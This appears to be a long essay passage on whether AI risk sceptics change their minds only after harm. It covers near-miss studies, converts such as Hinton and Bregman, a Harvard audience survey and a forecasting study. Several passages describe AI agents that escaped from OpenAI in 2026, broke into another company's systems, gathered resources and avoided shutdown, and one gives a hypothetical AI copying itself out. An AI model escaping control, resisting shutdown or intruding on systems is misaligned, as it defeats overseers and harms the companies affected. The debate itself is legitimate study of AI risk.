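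Gwern's claim that people find near misses reassuring has been tested with hurricanes. In the first of two studies in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) had participants decide whether to buy flood insurance. Participants were less likely to buy it if they had information about earlier occasions when a disaster could easily have happened but, by luck, did not. The effect appeared among members of the public and among people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes the second group as experts in those fields, so general knowledge of risk apparently did not prevent the effect.

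In the second study, researchers asked participants whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the stated probability of damage. Reading the odds had made most students careful in the button experiment, but here, hearing about a lucky near miss still made participants much less willing to leave, even though they knew the odds.

A lucky escape does not always have this effect. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, says people can see the same event either as a disaster that the system withstood (a resilient near miss) or as one that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss). People who see it as a vulnerable near miss are more likely to take precautions. A visible sign of the harm that could have followed often makes the difference. In Dillon and Tinsley's (2015) *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, participants who heard about a near miss with no bad consequences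 took fewer precautions than those who heard nothing or those who heard about a near miss with some conspicuous harm. The harmless version made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

Some people also lean towards one reading whatever the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency and predicts how people respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario. This is roughly what Gwern would expect. Suppose a company's AI tries to copy itself to an outside server and an engineer happens to notice. People inclined to see resilience will say the safeguards worked, while others will ask what would have happened if the engineer had not noticed. The company will usually be the first to describe the event, and it has a strong incentive to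 prefer the reassuring version.

It is less clear how far these results hold outside experiments. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says the research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. But most of that research uses imaginary scenarios, and studies of real storms have found weaker effects. Dillon herself cites work by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina fled Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

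A more recent study, *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 871 residents of areas at risk of flooding while Dorian was threatening Florida in 2019. The storm turned away, and 255 of them answered again several months later. Their average worry score had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but three other measures, including how likely they thought a flood was, showed no significant change. The study had no comparison group that Dorian never threatened, so even the small drop in worry may mean only that people feel calmer when no hurricane is coming. Real near misses probably do reassure people, but less than the imaginary ones do.

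### Eight conditions, and a pandemic that met most of them

In mid-2026 a group of writers on LessWrong, who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, listed eight conditions that an AI incident would have to meet to lead to effective action. They also mention COVID-19 as a case of enormous harm that did not lead to proper prevention. The table applies their conditions to the pandemic, treating it as a warning about the next one.

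| Condition | What it requires | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse | Met, as far as anyone knows |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive quickly enough for people to share "a moment" | Doubtful, since the deaths built up over years |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them re-examine their beliefs | Met for much of the public, but experts had expected a pandemic |
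| Attributed | People blame the right cause, which for AI incidents means AI | Partly met, since people blamed a virus but still disagree about its origin |
| Backlash | People turn against the source of the danger and don't ask for more of it | Doubtful, since some turned against vaccines instead |
| Response available | A workable policy is ready and has well-placed supporters | Largely met |

The writers put the death toll at between 15 and 35 million. They think governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare, though they don't measure how little. Governments could have bought stocks of protective equipment, plans for distributing vaccines, sewage tests for new diseases, and air filters or ultraviolet light for buildings. Readers who remember how quickly companies produced vaccines may find this verdict harsh. Still, few disasters in living memory have killed so many people,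 and the response was at best patchy.

Many conditions are hard to satisfy together. If an incident had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight, and these chances were independent, its chance of meeting them all would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Real conditions are not independent, and an incident might succeed without meeting all eight, so the figure only illustrates why a list like this leads to pessimism. The sulfanilamide deaths fit the list very well, including the condition that a bill was already pending.

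Of the two doubtful entries in the table, backlash may matter more for AI. A disaster can turn people against the remedy, as Yudkowsky observed of Americans who came out of the pandemic refusing vaccines. It can also increase demand for the technology that caused it. If people think only better AI can protect them from AI, an attack that convinces them AI is dangerous will bring in money for developers, which is the opposite of what advocates want.

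COVID-19 is weaker evidence that harm fails to change beliefs, because almost everyone who lived through 2020 now accepts that pandemics can happen. But steady attention and spending did not follow once the emergency had passed. By analogy, this suggests that an AI accident might convince many sceptics that the risk is real without changing the laws much.

### Whether harm fails, or only unclear harm

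Most of the evidence for this position comes from events that people could reasonably read in more than one way. The smoke might have been steam, Sydney hurt nobody, and the hurricanes missed. People behave differently when the danger is plain. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, part of a psychology course, describes a study led by the anthropologist Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard of 219 street disputes recorded by security cameras in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. Bystanders stepped in almost every time, and somebody was more likely to do so when more of them were present, which is the reverse of what happened in the smoky room. People who see a street fight have little doubt about what is happening, and they can see that everyone else has noticed it too.

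The near-miss experiments support the same conclusion, since conspicuous harm removed the false reassurance. So does de Wolf and colleagues' finding that people who had been through a flood worried more about flooding than those who hadn't, and thought it more likely.

Evidence from the 2008 earthquake in China's Sichuan province is harder to explain by ambiguity, because nobody in the devastated areas could have doubted that it had happened. Researchers asked residents afterwards how concerned they were about safety and health. *Psychological Typhoon Eye in the 2008 Wenchuan Earthquake* reported that concern was lowest where the destruction was worst, much as the air is calm at the centre of a typhoon. A follow-up, *Progression of the "Psychological Typhoon Eye" and Variations Since the Wenchuan Earthquake*, found the same pattern over a full year, and also found less concern among people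 who were closer to someone who had suffered injury or loss. The researchers suggest that people who must keep living with a danger may talk themselves into feeling safer. But the studies compared different places, not the same people before and after the earthquake, so other differences between the places may explain part of the result.

On balance, the research gives more support to the narrower claim that unclear events fail to persuade. Clear harm from a cause that people can name does seem to make many of them more careful about that cause. Advocates who expect an accident to change no minds therefore need a further premise, that harm from AI will usually be unclear. That premise has some plausibility, because several parties will often share the blame, including the company that built the system, the customer who set it up and the criminal who misused it, and each will have lawyers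 to contest it.

But people may also be quick to blame AI. Another of Elmore's readers, who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny, expects the public to overreact, and notes that people seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers. If so, an accident in which a machine clearly harmed someone could cause a lot of anger. But the anger would probably be directed at self-driving cars, and a sceptic could share it, demand that the cars be taken off the roads, and still dismiss talk of human extinction as science fiction.

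## The case that people can be persuaded before harm arrives

Some advocates think people can be persuaded before any accident happens. They believe most people who ignore distant AI risks have never thought about them for long, and that many would take them seriously if they did.

### Inattention or disbelief

In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, published in August 2026 in the newsletter The Real AI, David Krueger argues that people can be persuaded before harm arrives. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and, according to Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI*, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public. Like Holly Elmore, Krueger has met many people who hope for a warning shot, and finds this grim and mistaken. Over more than 15 years, Krueger has seen more and more people become concerned about AI, with the number growing very quickly since the start of 2026. Krueger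 thinks most of the rest would care if they understood the situation, but they aren't paying attention. People also get worked up about many things that matter less or aren't real problems, so in Krueger's view they clearly don't need to see deaths first.

Two of Krueger's examples fit this thesis badly because they involve present harm. The first is that job losses, which harm the people who lose work, could create the political will to stop AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Krueger counts among the events that draw attention to the risk. In that incident, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into another AI company's systems, harming that company. These examples suggest that people can be persuaded before a catastrophe, but they leave open whether people need some smaller harm first.

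Krueger has more recently argued that past hazards are a poor guide to how politicians will behave. Members of Congress who put off a drug law in the 1930s faced little personal danger, so they could wait for the outcry that followed a disaster. An AI that escaped control could kill the politicians too, possibly with no smaller disaster beforehand. Krueger expects politicians to treat the risk like a possible war with a rival power once they realise this. Krueger considers nuclear weapons the closest precedent, because governments understood what the weapons could do before anyone had set one off.

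Governments did understand it, and responded by building the bomb, partly because they feared an enemy would have it first. The disarmament proposals that Krueger mentions came after the war, when two cities had already been destroyed. Leaders who become convinced that AI is immensely powerful could likewise decide to speed up. The argument also depends on a belief that sceptics lack. A senator who thought AI might kill everyone in the Capitol would have reason to act, but the argument gives a senator who thinks this is nonsense no reason to reconsider. So whether sceptics can be persuaded before harm arrives depends on whether inattention really is the obstacle.

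The trend in public concern is less encouraging than Krueger's experience suggests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though advocates were talking more about extinction. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a similar loss of interest. A few years earlier, more than 30,000 people had signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and then people started using AI for work, school and family tasks such as planning children's birthday parties.

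Krueger probably meets many more people who follow AI closely than a pollster does, so both accounts could be true. The fall in concern could also have reversed during 2026. But if people heard more warnings and worried less, something other than a lack of information reduced their concern. Using AI without incident for everyday tasks, such as planning a birthday party, may have reassured them.

One reader of Krueger's post accepted the point about attention but rejected the other reasons. The reader thinks most people's beliefs are largely emotional and change when something visceral happens to them. In this view, people find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions, so logic about what is in a politician's interest would do little by itself to change minds.

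The same reader doubts that the visceral experience has to be real. Advocates could write detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which follows a leading AI company month by month as it loses control of its systems, or make films like *Slaughterbots*, about small killer drones, or even a video game. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's remark about the film that made an accidental nuclear war seem more likely. The same effect gives sceptics a fair reason for suspicion, because a vivid story can make an imaginary danger feel as likely as a real one.

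### How concern spreads without an alarm

Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay implied that people would not act on signs of danger until something made it respectable to do so. Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees that people are often ashamed to look frightened. She doubts they are waiting for an alarm, because she thinks alarms of the kind Yudkowsky describes hardly exist, even for fires.

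In a filmed repeat of the smoky room experiment, a fire alarm rings as well, and people sitting with calm actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do, and respond readily when a person in a vest tells them to go. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, where all ten people who died were in the restaurant. Some customers there had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying. These examples are thin evidence, and Grace admits she isn't sure how well supported the story about customers waiting to pay is.

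When fire alarms do get people to leave a building, Grace thinks it is partly because they wake those who are asleep and make an unbearable noise. In a school or student residence, someone in authority will also be angry with anyone who stays. Finally, an alarm gives cautious people an excuse to leave other than their own fear, though a frail mother who insists on going outside would give them an equally good one.

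Persuasion can happen gradually, without everyone changing their minds at once. Someone who wants to bring up AI at dinner can mention what the latest model did or a survey of researchers, which is easier than admitting they are scared.

Grace describes how concern normally grows in a group. Somebody asks, in a merely curious tone, whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders whether it is smoke. A third gets up to look. Each remark makit safer for the next person to show slightly more concern. The process can also run backwards. Grace and some colleagues once heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. They joked about bombs, other people joked back, and the conversation moved on, while Grace quietly searched for news on her phone.

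Once somebody leaves the building, leaving becomes easier for everybody else. Suppose ten people are sitting in a smoky room. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten will leave. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits until two others have gone, only the first person will leave, because everyone still in the room is waiting for at least two departures.

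The people in the two rooms are almost identical, but one room empties and nine people stay in the other. If opinion about AI works at all like this, years of inaction don't prove that most people can't be persuaded, and a few respected people who speak early could matter a lot. Grace suggests that the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that AI was a problem was more like a fire alarm than the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Hawking had taken responsibility for judging the danger, so other people could agree without relying on their own judgement.

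Grace qualifies the theory. The students who stayed in the smoke said they hadn't thought it was a fire, and groups may sometimes be right to calm a nervous individual. She also notices the same paralysis in situations that have nothing to do with fear, such as wearing a cape in public or leaving a large party without saying goodbye, so people may simply dislike standing out. Once a worry becomes associated with one political side, that side's supporters are embarrassed not to express it and their opponents are embarrassed to share it, so concern can stop spreading after it reaches half of society.

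She therefore advises people who had concluded that they should do nothing about AI not to panic on the grounds that no alarm will ever ring. She thinks they should read the evidence as it comes in and correct for their own reluctance to look silly.

### Gene splicing and spray cans

Grace supports the claim that people often act without an alarm by listing several dangers that caused a lot of concern before any single decisive event. Most get only a few lines, and she says she knows little about some of them. Two deserve a closer look because in both cases people restricted a technology before it was known to have harmed anyone.

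In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that an experiment might put genes from a tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and doctors, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed on voluntary guidelines that called for stricter precautions when the estimated risk of an experiment was higher. According to Grace, only a few people were concerned at first, and other scientists opposed them until the end.

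The warning was credible because it came from researchers in the field who were pausing their own work. It was also easy to heed because the technique was new, few laboratories used it, and no large industry depended on it yet. The pause lasted months, and the guidelines then allowed most of the research to go ahead with precautions. Researchers who ignored the guidelines also risked losing funding, since the main American funder of medical research soon made similar rules a condition of its grants.

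The feared epidemics never came, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. Sceptics can reasonably say that the biologists' fears were unfounded, though supporters can answer that the precautions were a small burden and worth taking when nobody knew the risk.

The second case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory, and Grace thinks its report led to a round of national bans. The United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada followed. British scientists did not report the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until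 1985.

The theory was credible because other chemists could test its steps in a laboratory and look for the products in the upper atmosphere. An official scientific body then checked the case. Banning the spray cans was cheap because manufacturers could use other gases as propellants and customers could switch to pump sprays or roll-on deodorants, as many had done before the bans.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and many industrial uses, and governments mostly left those alone at first. In 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, they agreed on an international treaty to cut CFC production. So governments acted on a prediction when that meant changing products like deodorant, but took the expensive step only after the damage was visible. The discovery may not have been the only reason for the treaty, since diplomats had been working towards an agreement for years.

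Both cases are evidence that governments and professions can restrict something before it has hurt anybody, but weaker evidence that sceptics can be converted. Some biologists left Asilomar still opposed, and large CFC manufacturers kept disputing the ozone theory long after the aerosol bans. The rules passed because enough people in the right positions were convinced and the others had little to lose by complying.

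Much of what AI safety advocates want would cost far more than giving up CFC aerosols did. Consumers could switch from spray deodorants to roll-ons, but a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres has no such easy substitute for superintelligence. Experts also disagree about whether AI would seek to escape human control, and no laboratory test can settle this in the way that measurements could settle how CFCs break down. The precedents are more encouraging for modest rules, such as compulsory safety tests, than for stopping development altogether.

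### Four converts and their reasons

Individual conversions test more directly whether sceptics must be harmed before they change their minds. The best-known converts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Both began to warn the public about extinction in 2023, Hinton after leaving his job at Google. AI had not harmed either of them, and it had made them famous. They had long known the argument that a machine cleverer than people might be dangerous, but had thought there was plenty of time. Both said that chatbots had then become capable much sooner than they had expected.

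Hinton and Bengio have remained worried. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports Hinton saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he put the risk above 50%. The first figure has a time limit and the second does not, which may explain part of the difference. In October 2025 both men signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio has praised the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) noted on its first anniversary. In 2026 he was still telling audiences that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI makes it irresponsible not to take precautions.

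The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman was also moved by what AI can do. In an essay from earlier in 2026, *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he cites the research group METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete, expressed as the time they would take a skilled person. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in 2026, a more than 1,400-fold increase. Bregman also drew on his own experience. He has never written a line of code, but AI had built him whole apps, including a voice-controlled teleprompter.

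By November he had added another reason. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, recalls agreeing for years with critics who called AI a con. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought, "what a waste of talent". Then he compared the two groups' predictions. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had written in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would be browsing the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Bregman decided to listen to the people whose predictions had been right.

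This is a sensible method for somebody who can't judge the technical arguments, and it doesn't require any harm. But people remember the forecasts that came true. Suppose 100 people publish predictions about AI, and each has a 3% chance of doing impressively well by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Kokotajlo got several specific things right, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but a fair comparison would include the worst predictions by people who feared AI and the best by people who didn't.

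The successful forecasts were also about what AI would be able to do. Someone who foresaw AI agents in 2021 has shown a good understanding of the technology's progress, but may still be wrong about whether such agents will want to kill us. Bregman's readers need other reasons to believe that they will.

Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, relies much more on argument. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains how he gave up several optimistic beliefs. One was that automation would keep making people richer, as it had since 1790. He came to think that AI might do every job better and more cheaply than people. Factory workers can sabotage machines and truck drivers can stop deliveries, so governments have to take some account of them. People with no useful work would lose this power, and Borretti sees no reason why a state that didn't need them would keep paying them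 an income.

Another belief was that engineers would solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, through ordinary trial and error. Borretti thinks this became less plausible when companies began to rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. In Borretti's view, reinforcement learning has made models more capable but harder to understand and more often misaligned. Borretti cites increasingly serious incidents.

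Borretti had also assumed that people would want to stay in control of AI. That assumption weakened as more people let AI write their articles and code, and consulted it about major life decisions. Borretti describes the change as "a slow, gradual accumulation of tiny little grains of evidence", which is very close to the process Grace expected.

Of the four, Borretti comes closest to having been harmed. He complains that AI has filled the internet with bad prose and has been a social disaster for software engineering, a craft he clearly values. A defender of the claim could say that he changed his mind because he had already lost something. But if annoyance at machine-written articles counts as harm, almost everyone who reads the internet has been harmed, and if the claim were true, we would expect many more converts than there are.

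AI's capability was therefore the main reason for Hinton and Bengio. Bregman had two main reasons, capability and the forecasters' record, which the other three don't emphasise. Borretti gives mostly arguments, supported by incidents and by what he saw people do. None of the four says he came to fear AI because it had hurt him.

For some people, though, incidents make the risk feel real when arguments had not. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the escaped AI agents of 2026 affected its author. The author already knew the argument that an AI with almost any goal will try to gain resources and avoid being shut down, but it seemed theoretical until agents did such things. Krueger's commenter would expect much the same, except that the author only had to read about the incident rather than suffer from it.

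People who become convinced that AI is dangerous need not make drastic demands. In his earlier essay, Bregman rejected a moratorium on AI because he thought development would move to autocracies. According to Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Bregman asked people after his later warning to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to others. Foster finds it ludicrous to announce the possible end of the world and then recommend a phone call to a senator. But people who want a treaty or a law usually have to begin with politicians and voters, however frightened they are.

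### How much a conversion proves

The strict claim that only harm changes sceptics' minds is false, because at least one sceptic sincerely changed their mind without having been harmed. Essays by converts, however many there are, cannot show how many other sceptics could change in the same way.

Suppose 100 former sceptics publish essays about how they came to fear AI. They could be 10% of 1,000 people who considered the evidence, or 1% of 10,000. Readers would see the same 100 essays in both cases, since people who stay sceptical rarely write about it.

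Some people also change their minds in the other direction. A post on The Deep Dish sets out the arguments that greatly lowered its author's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who treats Borretti's essay as evidence that arguments favour the advocates should give some weight to this post too. Both are good evidence that arguments can change people's beliefs about AI, but they don't show which belief is correct.

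The four converts are also unusual. Two are among the most cited scientists alive, and the other two regularly write about ideas. All four are used to following an argument to an uncomfortable conclusion and have the time to do so. An accountant who thinks AI is overrated may never read the material that persuaded them.

### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard audience survey avoids some of these problems because it recorded people's views before and after they heard the case. It also included people who were not persuaded, if they completed both surveys.

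At the event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper that reports the results, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

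About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Between the surveys, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

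The size of the change depended on how much people said they had heard about the subject before:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

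The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. The groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the well-informed kept theirs about the same. We would expect this pattern if Krueger is right that many people are unconcerned because they have not heard the arguments. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people.

Kestin and Soares surveyed no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject or heard a speaker argue that the risk is small. Some of the rise could therefore reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, although the answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left early. If all 40 had stayed and kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

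The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the survey included very few firm sceptics. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered almost the same question. Their median estimate was 5% and their average was 16.2%. The researchers were not told to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded, and many have since seen good reason to reconsider. But these researchers work on AI every day, so inattention to it can't explain their low estimates. Some may never have studied the arguments about extinction. Others had presumably heard them and found them weak, and another hour with Soares might not have changed their minds.

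## The sceptics' own case for waiting, and for putting present harms first

Some sceptics know the arguments for distant AI risks well. One group thinks it is sensible to wait for better evidence of a coming catastrophe. Another thinks advocates should focus instead on the people companies are already hurting with AI. Neither group accepts that a frightening experience is all it needs to be persuaded.

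### Strange claims and ordinary caution

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has publicly doubted stories of AI catastrophe since at least 2018. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he criticises *AI 2027*, and his first response to one of its endings is "Really? Really?" In that ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then decides that people are in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons and kills nearly everyone within hours.

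Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that this is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination in 2028, according to a betting market. Since somebody wins that nomination every four years and no technology has ever exterminated its makers, anyone who thinks extinction is more likely needs a very strong argument.

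Pinker also remarks that 2027, the single most likely year in the scenario's forecast, was only about six weeks away. But a peaceful 2027 would not refute the forecast, because the killing in the story comes three years later and the median dates were later than 2027 anyway. Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so he can doubt that AI will exterminate us and still want companies to make it safe. When Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, he declined because he thinks such contests are a poor way to seek the truth.

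The philosopher Dan Williams explains the principle behind this caution in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Many advocates predict that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. That would be the largest and fastest change in history. "Crazy things rarely happen", Williams writes, so a careful person starts out doubtful and asks for unusually good evidence.

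Williams calls his position responsible scepticism, and he sets strict conditions for it. A responsible sceptic doesn't deny what AI can plainly do, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Cautious forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of successful prediction) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

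Williams also thinks that none of the arguments for scepticism is conclusive. He says they show at most that advocates are wrong about speed and scale, and that the strongest ones leave advocates right about direction. He concludes that sceptics must allow that advocates might be right, and that societies should give that possibility heavy weight when making decisions.

Other sceptics expect AI to change the world but doubt that it will do so suddenly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal too, and their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) clarifies that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how fast people and organisations change will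 limit AI's effects more than how fast its abilities improve. For example, even if an AI diagnoses illness better than a hospital's doctors, the hospital still has to buy the system, insure it and retrain the staff.

If AI spreads at that pace, people should have time to notice trouble and respond. Kapoor and colleagues want more evidence before they believe in an AI takeover, but they would start preparing for damage now. They want serious reform of institutions, and they call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand damage and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They have also founded a research organisation to gather evidence, including on whether AI can speed up its own development.

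Slow organisations mainly delay lawful uses of AI. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 did not have to wait for anyone to approve a purchase, and neither does a criminal with a stolen model. So the slow spread of AI through hospitals is weak evidence about how quickly an AI outside anyone's control could do harm.

### One incident, two conclusions

A sceptic can reason correctly about new evidence and still change their view so little that they seem indifferent. Advocates often complain that people who say they are waiting for evidence don't change their minds when it arrives, as they ought to.

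Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and an advocate puts it at 20%. An AI system then escapes from its developer. Both agree that such an incident is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Each should then multiply their odds by ten, according to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

| | Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after |
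|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |
| Advocate | 20% | 1 to 4 | 10 to 4 | about 71% |

The two saw the same incident, agreed on how strong the evidence was, and made no mistakes. Each one's odds of catastrophe rose tenfold, but the gap between their probabilities grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70. The advocate now thinks catastrophe more likely than not, and may well mistake the sceptic's rise of less than one point for stubbornness.

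A series of incidents would reveal real stubbornness. A second incident, independent of the first and equally strong as evidence, should raise the sceptic's estimate to about 9%, and a third should raise it to about 50%. A sceptic who still says 1% after all three has either stopped revising the estimate or decided that the incidents are weaker evidence than both sides had agreed. In practice, incidents are seldom independent. Three escapes through the same fault in one company's software provide little more evidence than one.

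Bayes's rule doesn't determine anyone's starting probability, so the original 0.1% or 20% could also reflect prejudice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the right tool. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. One in six is a reasonable answer to how confident you are that a star will come up, because you know of only one star. Four in six is also reasonable if the question is whether a star could come up, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. CSET argues that the uncertainty about AI comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance. Part of the gap between 0.1% and 20% may therefore exist because sceptics report what the evidence has established, while advocates report what it leaves open.

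### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024 and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, whom the researchers called the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended many of them. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every fortnight each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study,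 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median in the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%, but little of this fall was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six people in the group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI.

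Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. This is some evidence against David Krueger's view that most people would care about the risk if they understood it, since these sceptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it. But the researchers had picked them for their scepticism, and the Harvard survey suggests that people who know less about the subject are easier to persuade.

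The groups differed partly over which outcome needs explaining. Many sceptics said that a long series of things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, while some in the concerned group said that a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five such steps, each with an even chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The risk of extinction is then about 3% if the steps lead to extinction, and about 97% if they lead to survival. The arithmetic is the same either way, so it can't be used to decide which list of steps is right.

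The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. The table gives the median answers for some of these events. For comparison with the last two columns, the groups' starting estimates were 0.10% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance that it happens | Concerned group's chance that it happens | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does |
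|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
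| AI, acting on its own, sways a democratic election | 0.3% | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |

The sceptics' answers count against the claim that only harm changes minds. They said that two disasters, the first causing at least 10,000 deaths or a billion dollars of damage and the second ten times as much, would raise their estimate to 1.3%. It would rise almost as much, to 1%, if evaluators found that AI had three dangerous abilities, even if nobody was hurt. These sceptics wanted proof that AI could and would do what the theory predicted.

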